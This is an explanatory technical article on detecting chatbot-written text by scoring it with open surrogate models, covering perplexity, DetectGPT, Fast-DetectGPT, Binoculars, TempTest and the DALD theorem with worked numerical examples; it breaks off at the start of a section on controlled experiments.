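# Scoring Text from Closed Chatbots with an Open Surrogate Model, and How Well It Transfers

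## Why detectors score text with a model that did not write it

Detectors of machine-written text classify a passage as the work of a person or of a language model. Many start by measuring how probable the passage is under a language model. They often cannot use the source model, the one that wrote the text, because the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini rarely let outsiders take this measurement, and a teacher or editor often does not know which chatbot to suspect. Detectors instead score the passage with a surrogate, a model whose weights anyone can download, such as OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 or the similar GPT-Neo.

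### Token probabilities and perplexity

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To generate text, software picks a token from that distribution, appends it and runs the model again. To score an existing text, the software looks up the probability the model gave to each token in the text, given the tokens before it.

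Take the sentence "The kettle began to whistle." and suppose that a model gives its six tokens these (invented) probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Rank | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.1 | 1 | 2.30 |
| kettle | 0.002 | 85 | 6.21 |
| began | 0.05 | 4 | 3.00 |
| to | 0.8 | 1 | 0.22 |
| whistle | 0.25 | 2 | 1.39 |
| . | 0.5 | 1 | 0.69 |

A token's rank is its place in the vocabulary when sorted from most to least probable; "whistle" is second here, perhaps behind "boil". Surprisal is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so improbable tokens have high surprisal. The probability of the whole sentence is the product of its six token probabilities, or one in a million. Because each added token lowers this probability, detectors average the log probabilities over tokens. This average is the text's log-likelihood, here −13.8 / 6, or about −2.3. Perplexity is the exponential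 of the average surprisal, here 10.

Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, a benchmark of detectors, use the same calculation for a text of T tokens. With q for the surrogate's probabilities, it is:

perplexity(x) = exp( −(1/T) · Σₜ log q(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) )

A perplexity of k means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among k equally likely options (*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, 2026). One odd word can raise the perplexity of a short text a lot. If the sentence said the kettle began to "sulk", and the model gave that word a probability of 0.00025, the perplexity would rise from 10 to about 32 with the other five probabilities unchanged.

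### Why machine text tends to be predictable

The survey *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024) gives the usual explanation that a language model writes by selecting high-probability words, so its output has low perplexity under that same model. This is roughly right but incomplete, because a model that samples tokens strictly in proportion to their probabilities will also draw improbable tokens, of which there are tens of thousands.

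Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, measured how much the sampling method affects the perplexity of generated text. They had GPT-2 Large continue the openings of web pages, 5,000 passages per method, and computed the perplexity of those passages under the same model. The methods differ in how they treat improbable tokens. A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the likely tokens. Top-k sampling allows only the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling allows the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total.

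| Text | Perplexity under GPT-2 Large |
|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 |
| Unrestricted sampling | 22.73 |
| Nucleus sampling, total 0.95 | 13.13 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 |
| Top-k, k = 40, with temperature 0.7 | 3.48 |

Text sampled from a model without restrictions was less predictable than human writing, and also incoherent. Machine text had low perplexity because of the settings people used to make it readable. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that people avoid stating the obvious, so their prose keeps shifting to less probable, more informative words.

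Chatbots are also predictable because, after the initial training on text, developers tune them to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, compared Llama 2 and Llama 3 models before and after this tuning and estimated the effective number of plausible next tokens. Tuning cut that number by a factor of two to five overall, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer. A tuned model therefore has few improbable tokens left for the sampling settings to remove.

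All of these figures come from models scoring their own output. A surrogate is useful only if the text is also predictable to a model that did not write it, and it often is. Baidya and colleagues used the smallest GPT-2 to score answers from HC3, a collection of questions with replies by people and by ChatGPT. The median perplexity was 44.31 for the human answers and 11.35 for ChatGPT's. The gap was much narrower in van Nuenen's *Voice Under Revision* (2026), in which three newer models rewrote 300 personal stories to improve them. The originals had an average perplexity of 22.8 under GPT-2, compared with 17.7 for the rewrites by GPT-5.4, 20.7 for those by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 21.8 for those by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of the human phrasing presumably survived in the rewrites, so they are weak evidence about text that the same models write from scratch.

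Human and machine text also overlap considerably in perplexity. On 200 samples, *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports a mean GPT-2 perplexity of 40.0 for human text (standard deviation 19.3) and 30.2 for machine text (standard deviation 12.2), so many of the human texts must have been more predictable than many of the machine texts. The machine text was also harder to compress with an ordinary file compressor, so its predictability does not mean it was repetitive. Van Nuenen likewise found that the rewrites used a more varied vocabulary than the originals.

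### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

Researchers were scoring text with surrogate models before ChatGPT existed. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages during 2019, the smallest version in February and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. In between, the company published samples from the largest version but kept the model private. *GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) used the small public version to analyse such samples.

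GLTR is a visual tool that colours each word by its rank under the scoring model: green for the top 10, yellow for the top 100, red for the top 1,000 and purple for the rest. Human prose shows more red and purple than machine text. Gehrmann and colleagues reasoned that generators draw from the most probable tokens, and hypothesised that another large model would also rank those tokens highly. Lavergne and colleagues had found the opposite pattern in 2008, when generators were much cruder, and the GLTR paper attributes the reversal to better language models.

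Gehrmann and colleagues tested the idea on 50 articles from each of three human and three machine sources. Two of the machine sources were the largest GPT-2 under different sampling settings, and the third was the Washington Post's automated system for local sports and election reports. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a random machine text scores as more machine-like than a random human text. Average word probability gave 0.71, though this varied widely across test splits (±0.25). The share of words in each of the four colour bands gave 0.87, and a baseline that only counted words gave 0.63. In a separate study, 35 students told real from generated text with 54% accuracy unaided and 72% with the coloured display. The samples were small, and both GPT-2 settings (a temperature of 0.7, and top-k with k = 40) make text especially predictable.

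In OpenAI's own tests, a detector that used the source model's probabilities was less accurate than a simpler classifier. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that a threshold on a text's total probability under the largest GPT-2 classified GPT-2 text from top-k sampling with 83% to 85% accuracy. A classifier trained on the frequencies of words and word pairs reached 93% to 97% on the same kind of text.

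In the company's notes on these baselines, Clark, Radford and Wu report that the smallest GPT-2 detected the largest one's top-k text as well as the largest did itself. This result matters more for later work. The largest model, however, was rather poor at detecting the smallest one's output. They also found, as Holtzman and colleagues describe, that top-k text was more probable than human text and unrestricted samples were less probable.

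When OpenAI released the largest model that November, it said one purpose was "to facilitate detection of outputs of GPT-2 models". From then on, anyone could score GPT-2 text with GPT-2. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and soon became the most common source of machine text, but outsiders could not use it to score text. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023) noted in *DetectGPT* that most public interfaces to language models could still score user-supplied text, but that ChatGPT was a notable exception.

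A detector needs the probability of each token in an existing passage, but a chat service takes a message and returns new text. Estimating the probabilities by querying the service repeatedly would work poorly. A token with a probability of 0.002, like "kettle" above, would appear about once in 500 attempts, and the detector would have to repeat the sampling at every position in the passage. A chatbot also answers messages, which is a different task from continuing someone's essay from the middle of a sentence.

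Even with access to the source model, a detector could not compute the exact probabilities the chatbot used, because those depended on the writer's prompt, which the detector does not see. Gehrmann and colleagues raised this limitation in 2019.

### The procedure, step by step

Detection with a surrogate takes four steps:

1. **Choose an open model.** It has to give a probability for every token. GPT-2, GPT-Neo-2.7B and Falcon-7B are common choices. The surrogate splits the passage into its own tokens, which may differ from those that the source model used.
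2. **Run the passage through it once.** Because the whole text is already there, a single pass gives the distribution at every position. Long texts need several overlapping passes; Baidya and colleagues used windows of 512 tokens and moved them along by 256.
3. **Reduce the token probabilities to one score.** The simplest scores are log-likelihood, perplexity and average rank. DetectGPT compares the passage with slightly rewritten versions of itself, and its successor Fast-DetectGPT compares each token with the alternatives in the same context.
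4. **Compare the score with a threshold.** The detector flags a passage that falls on the machine-like side.

The threshold needs to be chosen carefully because it strongly affects the false positive rate, the share of human texts that a detector wrongly flags. *Who Writes What*, a 2025 study of how author roles affect detection, reports this rate at thresholds that a user might pick by default. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 47.3% of the human texts at a threshold of 0.25 and 1.7% at 0.95. GLTR flagged 99.3% at 0.5 and 0.05% at 0.95. A raw score therefore means little until it is compared with the same surrogate's scores on human writing of the relevant kind.

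A detector of this type is zero-shot, meaning that it applies a threshold to a language model's score without being trained on labelled human and machine texts. Choosing the threshold still requires some human texts. Detection is white-box when the scoring model is the source model, and black-box when the detector has no access to the source. Papers use these terms differently. Mitchell and colleagues reserve "zero-shot" for a source model that scores its own output, while *A Survey on Detection of LLMs-Generated Content* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2023) classifies detection as white-box even when a service provides only the probabilities of its five most likely tokens.

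### Reading an AUROC

AUROC is the most common measure in this literature because it needs no threshold. *Glimpse* (2024) defines it as above, with 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 for perfect ranking. Below 0.5, the ranking is reversed. *DetectZoo* (2026), a toolkit that runs many detectors on common datasets, reports results for plain log-likelihood on both sides of 0.5. On news articles, the AUROC was 0.52 for ChatGPT, 0.43 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for the open model Qwen2-7B. On passages from SQuAD, a question-answering dataset built on Wikipedia, the figures were 0.70, 0.54 and 0.45. Machine text tends to be more predictable than human text, but not on all material.

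A high AUROC can also mislead. Suppose a detector scores 100 human and 100 machine texts. Five of the human texts are formulaic and look more machine-like than every machine text, and the other 95 look less machine-like than every machine text. A random machine text then looks more machine-like than a random human text 95% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.95. If a university will accept a false positive rate of 1%, or one of these 100 human texts, the threshold has to be above the other four formulaic texts, and so above every machine text. Recall, the share of machine texts that the detector catches, is then zero.

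In the reverse case, five machine texts score below every human text and the other 95 score above every human text. The AUROC is again 0.95, but recall at the same false positive rate is 95%.

Real detectors show milder versions of this. In *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models*, Tufts, Zhao and Li (2024) report a detector that had an AUROC of 0.89 on one task but caught fewer than 20% of the machine texts at a 1% false positive rate. They argue that recall at a fixed false positive rate should be the standard measure, and the more recent benchmark *ARB* (2026) uses it as its main measure. This is the right figure for anyone who might accuse a student based on a score, but much of the research on surrogates reports only AUROC.

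### Separation and matching are different questions

Researchers need only texts of known origin to test whether a surrogate's score separates chatbot text from human text. To test whether the surrogate's probabilities match those of the model that wrote the text, they need that model's own probabilities, which are mostly unavailable for closed chatbots.

A surrogate model can distinguish a chatbot's text from human text without closely matching the chatbot's own probabilities. In the HC3 experiment, ChatGPT's answers had a median perplexity of 11.35 under the smallest GPT-2 model and 6.38 under the largest. Because the two models share a vocabulary and scored the same texts, they cannot both be close to ChatGPT's probabilities. Both still separated ChatGPT's answers from human ones well, with AUROCs of 0.91 for the smallest and 0.89 for the largest.

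Even the model that wrote a text may not separate it from human writing by perplexity. When Holtzman and colleagues scored nucleus samples with the model that had produced them, the perplexity was 13.13, against 12.38 for human text. That leaves little difference for a perplexity threshold to detect, however accurate the probabilities are.

Wong, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *kNNProxy* that zero-shot detection stays strong only when the surrogate's distribution closely matches the source's. The GPT-2 results are hard to reconcile with that as a general rule, although they come from question-and-answer text by one early chatbot.

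## What a surrogate's score measures, in theory

Log-likelihood is the simplest of these scores, and a line of algebra shows what it measures when the scoring model did not write the text. At some point in a passage, let p(v) be the probability that the source model picks token v next, and let q(v) be the probability that the surrogate gives the same token. The token's surprisal under the surrogate is −log q(v). Its average over the tokens that the source would pick is:

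Σᵥ p(v) · [−log q(v)] = Σᵥ p(v) · [−log p(v)] + Σᵥ p(v) · log[p(v)/q(v)] = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of p, which is high when the source spreads its choices over many tokens. KL(p‖q) is the KL divergence, the extra surprisal from using q to score text that p produced. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The sum is called the cross-entropy. If h is the distribution over the next word a person would write, the expected surprisal of human text is H(h) + KL(h‖q) by the same steps.

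The identity also holds for whole passages, because the log probability of a passage is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it. Here p has to be the distribution the chatbot sampled from, including the effects of its prompt and temperature.

On average, then, the surrogate finds machine text more predictable than human text when

H(p) + KL(p‖q) < H(h) + KL(h‖q)

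This requires only that KL(p‖q) be smaller than H(h) − H(p) + KL(h‖q), not that it be zero. A surrogate can therefore be quite wrong about a chatbot and still meet this condition if the chatbot's choices are much narrower than a person's.

### A worked example

This example uses one position with three possible tokens. The probabilities are invented, and the last three columns are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

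| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Entropy | KL divergence from surrogate | Expected surprisal under surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.94 |
| Human | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.03 | 0.02 | 1.05 |
| Chatbot A | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| Chatbot B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 1.41 | 1.80 |

A likelihood detector can detect Chatbot A because its text has an expected surprisal of 0.61 under the surrogate, against 1.05 for human text. The surrogate models human text much better than Chatbot A's, with KL divergences of 0.02 and 0.23 respectively. Detection works because Chatbot A is even more likely than the surrogate to produce text that the surrogate rates as probable.

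Chatbot B's text is about as predictable under its own model as Chatbot A's is under A's, but Chatbot B assigns high probability to a token that the surrogate rates as unlikely. Its text scores 1.80, so the detector ranks it as more human than the human text.

Access to the source model would help in both cases. If the text were scored with Chatbot A's probabilities, Chatbot A's output would average 0.38 and the human text 1.59, a gap of 1.22 instead of 0.44. With Chatbot B's probabilities, Chatbot B's output would average 0.39 and the human text 2.42.

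Even a perfect match between the surrogate and the source model does not guarantee detection. Holtzman and colleagues scored unrestricted samples from GPT-2 Large with the same model, so the KL divergence was zero. But the samples' entropy was so high that they ranked as less predictable than human text.

### Topic and prompt

The example compares authors at the same point in the same text. Real detectors compare passages on different subjects, and the subject affects surprisal a great deal. Suppose a person writes something formulaic, where the surrogate's probabilities are (0.96, 0.02, 0.02) and the person's are (0.90, 0.05, 0.05). The expected surprisal is 0.43, lower than Chatbot A's 0.61 in the ordinary context, so a threshold on raw likelihood that flags Chatbot A's text would also flag this person's.

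Leaving out the prompt can cause the opposite error. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, call this the capybara problem. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. Given that request, a capybara peering through a telescope is fairly predictable. But the open model Falcon scored the answer without the request, and the average surprisal was 2.20, well above the mean for both the human and the machine texts in their data, so a perplexity detector would have classified the answer as human.

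*Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) attributes the fault to a missing term. The best evidence of authorship is the probability of the text if a machine wrote it divided by its probability if a person did. A likelihood detector uses the surrogate to approximate the first probability and leaves out the second, so it ranks texts by how typical they are, and formal human prose is very typical. In the paper's tests, scores based on absolute predictability ranked formal human writing as more machine-like than informal writing, while scores that adjusted for the local context did not.

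DetectGPT, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars each make such an adjustment by comparing the passage's probability with that of other text that could have appeared in its place.

### DetectGPT: comparing a passage with its rewrites

DetectGPT rests on a hypothesis by Mitchell and colleagues that a model's own text sits near a local peak of its log probability, so that small rewrites usually lower it. Rewrites of human text may raise or lower it. The procedure is:

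1. Hide random two-word spans of the passage until 15% of its words are hidden.
2. Have T5, a model trained to fill gaps in text, write replacements.
3. Repeat this to get about 100 rewrites.
4. Compute the log probability of the original and of every rewrite under the scoring model.
5. Subtract the rewrites' average from the original's value, and divide by the rewrites' standard deviation.

With r for the process that produces a rewrite x̃ from a passage x, the perturbation discrepancy under a surrogate is:

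d(x) = log q(x) − average of log q(x̃) over rewrites x̃ from r

Suppose a machine-written passage has a log probability of −250 and its rewrites average −262 with a standard deviation of 6. Its normalised score is 2. A human-written passage at −310, whose rewrites average −309 with the same standard deviation, scores about −0.2. Neither score depends on the passage's overall level of probability. Mitchell and colleagues report that dividing by the standard deviation typically added about 0.02 to the AUROC.

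The name "probability curvature" comes from calculus. For a smooth function f of one variable, f(x) − ½[f(x+1) + f(x−1)] is approximately −½f″(x). On an even slope, the gain on one side cancels the loss on the other and the result is zero. At a peak, both neighbours are lower and the result is positive. A function of many variables has a matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian, and the sum of its diagonal entries (its trace) adds up the curvature along all the axes. Hutchinson's estimator finds this trace by averaging over random directions, which gives:

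−½ · trace of the Hessian of f at x ≈ f(x) − average of f(x + z) over random steps z

The right-hand side has the form of the perturbation discrepancy, with log probability as f. Text has no smooth coordinates, so Mitchell and colleagues treat a T5 rewrite as a small random step in a space of meanings. This interpretation is not a proof, but it does explain why the rewrites have to be sensible. Random words would lower the probability of any passage, whoever wrote it, and the method worked poorly when they were used to fill the gaps.

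The cross-entropy identity shows what happens when a surrogate does the scoring. Let p̃ be the distribution of texts that results from rewriting the source's output. The expected discrepancy for source text is:

[H(p̃) + KL(p̃‖q)] − [H(p) + KL(p‖q)]

This score is how much rewriting raises the text's surprisal under the surrogate. The method works only if the rise is larger for machine text than for human text.

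If the surrogate underestimates the probability of all text about capybaras by the same factor, the error cancels when DetectGPT compares the original with its rewrites. But an error that affects only particular phrasings can change the score. If the chatbot often writes "delve into", and both T5 and the surrogate assign a higher probability to "look at", the rewrites will look more probable than the original, and the score will fall. DetectGPT therefore needs a surrogate that, like the chatbot, tends to assign the chatbot's wording a higher probability than T5's alternatives.

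### Fast-DetectGPT: comparing each token with its alternatives

DetectGPT has to run the scoring model on about 100 rewrites of each passage. In *Fast-DetectGPT*, Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewrites with a comparison at each token, which cut the computing time for one set of news articles from about 22 hours to 4 minutes. They argue that machines tend to produce probable tokens because they learned from the writing of many people at once, while an individual picks words to express a particular meaning.

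The method uses a scoring model, q, and a sampling model, s, which supplies the alternatives. For texts from unknown sources, the authors used GPT-Neo-2.7B for scoring and GPT-J for sampling. Write cₜ for the tokens before position t. Then:

μₜ = Σᵥ s(v | cₜ) · log q(v | cₜ)

σₜ² = Σᵥ s(v | cₜ) · [log q(v | cₜ)]² − μₜ²

curvature(x) = [log q(x) − Σₜ μₜ] / √(Σₜ σₜ²)

In words:

1. Run both models over the passage once.
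2. At each position, find the mean and variance of the log probability that q gives to a token drawn from s.
3. Add up the means and the variances over the passage.
4. See how far the passage's actual log probability lies above the summed mean, in standard deviations.

The software scores every alternative token after the passage's real preceding words, so it never has to build or rescore a new text. By default, it draws 10,000 alternative tokens at each position. The formulas above instead give the exact answer by summing over the vocabulary, with almost the same detection accuracy.

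When one model does both jobs, μₜ is minus the entropy of its prediction, and the top line of the curvature becomes log-likelihood plus entropy. Bao and colleagues had not expected such an elementary combination of two old baselines to be competitive. It measures whether a text is more predictable than the model expected text to be at that point. The invented example shows the effect, with the surrogate in both roles:

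| Author and context | Surprisal | Surrogate's entropy | Entropy minus surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A, ordinary | 0.61 | 0.94 | +0.33 |
| Human, ordinary | 1.05 | 0.94 | −0.11 |
| Human, formulaic | 0.43 | 0.20 | −0.23 |
| Chatbot B, ordinary | 1.80 | 0.94 | −0.86 |

The formulaic human writer no longer looks more machine-like than Chatbot A, but Chatbot B still looks the most human of all. The correction subtracts the same number from every author's score in a given context, so it makes scores comparable across contexts but cannot fix a wrong ranking within one.

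Entropy alone is a poor indicator of authorship. Mitchell and colleagues treated high entropy as a sign of machine text because that was the more common pattern in their data. *DetectLLM* (2023) found that this assumption should be reversed for text sampled at low temperature. Entropy does not cause this problem as part of the curvature, because there it serves only as the baseline for the likelihood.

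When a separate model does the sampling, some of the scoring model's errors cancel exactly. Suppose GPT-Neo spreads probability too evenly across tokens, as if someone had raised its temperature. This multiplies all its log probabilities by one factor and adds a constant at each position. Subtracting the mean removes the constants, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor, so the curvature is unchanged. Errors in which tokens are more probable than others do not cancel, so Fast-DetectGPT still needs a surrogate that ranks tokens roughly correctly.

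### Binoculars: dividing by the surprisal of another model's predictions

Binoculars, the method that Hans and colleagues proposed, also uses two models. It divides the passage's log perplexity, which is its average surprisal under q, by what they call its log cross-perplexity:

log cross-perplexity = −(1/T) · Σₜ Σᵥ s(v | cₜ) · log q(v | cₜ)

Binoculars score = log perplexity / log cross-perplexity

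By default, s is Falcon-7B and q is Falcon-7B-Instruct, a version of it tuned to follow instructions. The paper's general formula is inconsistent with its prose about which model makes the predictions and which one scores them, but the default set-up follows the formula above. *CrisisFake* (2026), a benchmark on posts about disasters, similarly describes the implementation as using the "performer" model for the perplexity and the "observer" only in the denominator.

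The log cross-perplexity is the quantity −μₜ from Fast-DetectGPT, averaged over positions. The two methods start from the same ingredients. Fast-DetectGPT subtracts and divides by a standard deviation, while Binoculars takes a ratio. A score below 1 means that the passage's actual words surprised q less than the predictions of s did. Hans and colleagues set the threshold at 0.901 and flag anything below it. Some of their examples show the denominator at work:

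| Text | Log perplexity | Log cross-perplexity | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capybara passage, by GPT-4 | 2.20 | about 3.0 | 0.73 | machine |
| US Constitution | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.76 | machine |
| "Blowin' in the Wind" | 1.12 | 1.22 | 0.92 | human |
| Excerpt from a Harry Potter book | 2.59 | 2.69 | 0.97 | human |

(The cross-perplexity for the capybara passage follows from the other two numbers.) By perplexity alone, the capybara passage looks more human than the Bob Dylan song. Dividing by the cross-perplexity corrects this, because text of that sort is hard to predict and Falcon predicted the actual words better than the context would suggest. The Constitution is misclassified because language models have largely memorised it, which makes it much more predictable than even a predictable context would suggest.

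The correction is computed without the prompt, so it estimates how difficult a context is only from the preceding words in the passage. When "capybara" first appears, the passage takes the full penalty for an unexpected word. The baseline rises only for later words, which have the odd subject in their context. The correction would therefore help less with a short answer that keeps introducing new subjects.

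Hans and colleagues state that the two scoring models must be more similar to each other than either is to a human writer. They found that models of similar performance worked best. The method can work with the same model in both roles, but in their tests a tuned q was better, and detection improved almost steadily as they tuned it further. One likely reason is that a heavily tuned model's entropy can be close to zero, which makes it a poor denominator. Predictions from the untuned partner keep the denominator larger.

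A ratio cancels errors that multiply the numerator and denominator by the same factor, but not errors that add the same amount to both. A change in the scoring model's temperature can therefore alter the ratio, whereas it leaves Fast-DetectGPT's score exactly the same. The ratio also still misclassifies Chatbot B as human. With the invented surrogate in both roles, Chatbot A scores 0.65, the human 1.12 and Chatbot B 1.92. Unpredictable text of any origin scores as human. Random strings of Falcon tokens averaged about 1.35, compared with about 1 for human writing.

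### Tokenizers and text length

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, and models from different families usually have different tokenizers. This complicates the comparison of p with q, because next-token probabilities over different vocabularies cannot be compared entry by entry. One can still compare the probabilities the two models give to whole strings. Separation is less affected, because the surrogate splits human and machine texts by the same rules.

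Perplexities from different surrogates are not directly comparable. If two models both give a passage a total surprisal of 300 nats, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 130, the perplexities are about 20 and 10. A threshold chosen for one surrogate therefore can't be assumed to work for another.

Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars multiply one model's probability for each token by the other model's log probability for the same token, so the two models must share a vocabulary. In practice, this limits the choice to closely related models. DetectGPT doesn't have this restriction because its scoring model receives T5's rewrites as ordinary text.

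Longer passages are easier to tell apart because their average surprisal varies less by chance. In the invented example, one token each from Chatbot A and the human would give an AUROC of 0.71, while 25 independent tokens from each would give one above 0.99. Real tokens are not independent, however. A formulaic subject lowers surprisal throughout a passage, and adding more text of the same kind does not remove that effect.

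A text's length also changes its score. In Fast-DetectGPT's formula, the numerator grows in proportion to the number of tokens and the denominator in proportion to the square root of that number. If every position resembled the invented one, Chatbot A's expected curvature would be 0.6 for one token, 3.0 for 25 tokens and 6.0 for 100, so a single threshold would treat short and long texts differently.

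This can make a detector appear to work when it doesn't. Suppose that human and machine texts both score 0.1 per token on this scale, so the detector has no real signal. Machine texts of 300 tokens would average 1.7, and human texts of 100 tokens only 1.0. The AUROC on these texts would be well above 0.5 because of length alone. Kempton, Burrell and Cheverall (2025), in *TempTest*, warn that some papers have compared machine texts of 200 or 300 tokens with much shorter human texts.

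Binoculars avoids this drift because it divides one per-token average by another. Hans and colleagues plotted scores against length and found that length was a poor indicator of whether a text was human. The code that *CrisisFake* describes still has a smaller flaw. The denominator averages over every position, including special tokens that are not part of the text, while the numerator covers only the positions it scores. The effect should be greatest in very short posts. DetectGPT has trouble with long texts, since T5 may not fill the gaps reliably when there are more than 20 at once.

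### The trace of the decoding rule

The source's distribution p comes from a model's raw predictions and a decoding rule, such as a temperature or a top-k limit, which determines how the software samples from them. Kempton and colleagues argue that the rule leaves its own trace in the text, which does not depend on how well the model imitates people.

At temperature τ, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/τ and then rescales the results to add up to 1:

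p_τ(v | cₜ) = p(v | cₜ)^(1/τ) / Σ_w p(w | cₜ)^(1/τ)

In this formula, p stands for the model's raw probabilities, and the denominator varies with the context. With τ = 0.5, the software squares the probability of each possible next token and divides by the sum of the squares. That sum is 0.82 if two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.50 if each has a probability of 0.5. A rule that squared the probabilities of whole passages would divide them all by the same number. The usual rule divides by a smaller number where the probabilities are more evenly spread, so passages that go through such contexts become more common than they would be under the whole-passage rule. Kempton and colleagues call this local normalization distortion.

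They derive a test for it from a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, a model writes the passage by sampling from its raw probabilities. If it lands tails, the model samples at temperature τ. Let ε(x) be the product of the denominators along the passage. By Bayes' rule, tails is more likely than heads exactly when this score is below zero:

TempTest(x) = (1/T) · [log ε(x) − (1/τ − 1) · log p(x)]

This is a true likelihood ratio, but it compares two ways of sampling from one model and has no term for human writing. Kempton and colleagues say they have no theoretical explanation for why human text should resemble raw sampling. They rely on the intuition that people do not choose words by rescaling probabilities, and on experiments in which the test worked. They add that zero may not be the best threshold when a surrogate does the scoring.

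TempTest also helps explain Fast-DetectGPT. For a temperature τ just below 1, log ε(x) is approximately −(1/τ − 1) times the summed entropy of the model's predictions. Substituting this into TempTest's formula gives a score proportional to −(log-likelihood + entropy), which is the numerator of the single-model curvature with its sign reversed. Fast-DetectGPT is therefore close to the best possible test for text sampled at a temperature slightly below 1. Consistent with this, the two methods had the same average AUROC on short GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 passages when GPT-Neo scored the text and TempTest assumed a temperature of 0.9.

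By the same algebra, if a model samples from its raw probabilities and then scores its own text, the expected log probability at each position is exactly minus the entropy, so the numerator of the curvature should average zero. But in *Fast-DetectGPT*, Bao and colleagues reported curvatures of around 3 for machine text scored by its source, and close to 0 for human text. Something in the generation process must have favoured probable tokens. Kempton and colleagues note that Hugging Face's widely used software applies a top-k limit of 50 unless the user turns it off, and that at least three papers reporting results for raw sampling had left it on. This could be the cause, but Kempton and colleagues do not name the papers, so it is unclear whether *Fast-DetectGPT* was among them.

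Human text should score near zero if the scoring model is as uncertain about it as it should be, so that the model's average surprisal equals its average entropy. For this purpose, a good surrogate models human writing well. It does not have to resemble the chatbot, provided that the chatbot favors tokens that people also find likely.

Temperature sampling leaves no trace when the temperature is 1, so TempTest has no power in that case. A similar test is possible for top-k sampling, but the signal from nucleus sampling is very small. *Local Normalization Distortion and the Thermodynamic Formalism of Decoding Strategies* (Kempton and Burrell, 2025) later studied the distortion across decoding rules more generally. Companies do not always disclose the decoding rules their chatbots use, so someone building a detector may not know which trace to look for.

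### What DALD's theorem proves

*DALD* (Zeng, Tang and colleagues, 2024) presents a distribution alignment method, which fine-tunes a surrogate on the source model's output to bring its token probabilities closer to the source's. The paper gives a theorem about Fast-DetectGPT's curvature when one model does both the sampling and the scoring. Suppose that, under the source model, the curvature of machine passages exceeds that of human passages by at least Δ. Then, given enough training text, the fine-tuned surrogate's curvature for a passage will, with high probability, be within Δ/3 of the source's.

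A gap therefore remains when the surrogate replaces the source. If the source's scores are 3 for machine text and 0 for human text, the surrogate's must be at least 2 for machine text and at most 1 for human text, which leaves at least a third of the original gap.

The proof begins with the cross-entropy identity. Fine-tuning minimises H(p) + KL(p‖q), and since H(p) is fixed, the only way to reduce the sum is to reduce the KL divergence. Zeng and colleagues then assume that fine-tuning succeeds, leaving a divergence of at most ε in almost every context. They write that they are "taking quite a liberty" here. From that assumption:

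1. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, implies that no token's probability differs between the two models by more than √(ε/2).
2. The log probability of each token in the passage then differs by at most √(ε/2)/C, where C is the smallest probability that either model gives to a token in the passage.
3. A similar bound limits the difference between the models' entropies.
4. If ε is small enough, the authors conclude, the curvatures differ by no more than Δ/3.

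The second step requires a very small ε. For a passage of 100 tokens in which the least expected token has a probability of 0.002, like "kettle" in the earlier example, keeping this part of the error below 1 nat requires an ε of about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats per token. The paper assumes that the number of training texts grows as 1/ε², so this would take roughly 10¹⁸ texts, ignoring unknown constants. Zeng and colleagues trained on 5,000, so this bound does not explain why their surrogate was effective in practice.

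The proof has other gaps. The curvature is a fraction, and the proof bounds only the two terms in the numerator, without showing that the standard deviations in the denominator are close. It also assumes that both models share a vocabulary, but GPT-4 and the main surrogate, Llama 2, do not. The training texts come from the source model, yet the conclusion also has to hold for human passages, where the models may disagree more. The stated sample size shrinks as Δ gets smaller, although a narrower gap should require more data, so the fraction in the theorem is presumably inverted. Most of these gaps seem fixable with further assumptions. But the argument depends mostly on the assumption that fine-tuning succeeds, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

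The theorem gives no guarantee for an unaltered GPT-2, because no training has brought its probabilities closer to the chatbot's and nothing limits the KL divergence. GPT-2 may still work, since a surrogate can rank texts correctly even when its errors exceed the theorem's limit. This happens with Chatbot A at a single position. When Chatbot A scores the text, the expected curvature is 0 for its own output and −1.47 for the human's, so Δ is 1.47 and the theorem would allow errors of up to 0.49. Under the surrogate, the values are 0.60 and −0.21. The errors are therefore 0.60 and 1.26, both above the limit, but the surrogate still ranks the chatbot's text as more machine-like than the human's.

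## Controlled experiments with open models

When the source model is also open, researchers can measure how much performance is lost by using a surrogate, because they can score the same texts with both models. The size of this loss for a real surrogate can't be worked out from theory. Researchers usually arrange the results in a grid, with a row for each source and a column for each surrogate. The diagonal shows the white-box results, where each model scores its own text. The texts are the same across a row, so any difference from the diagonal result comes only from the change of scoring model.

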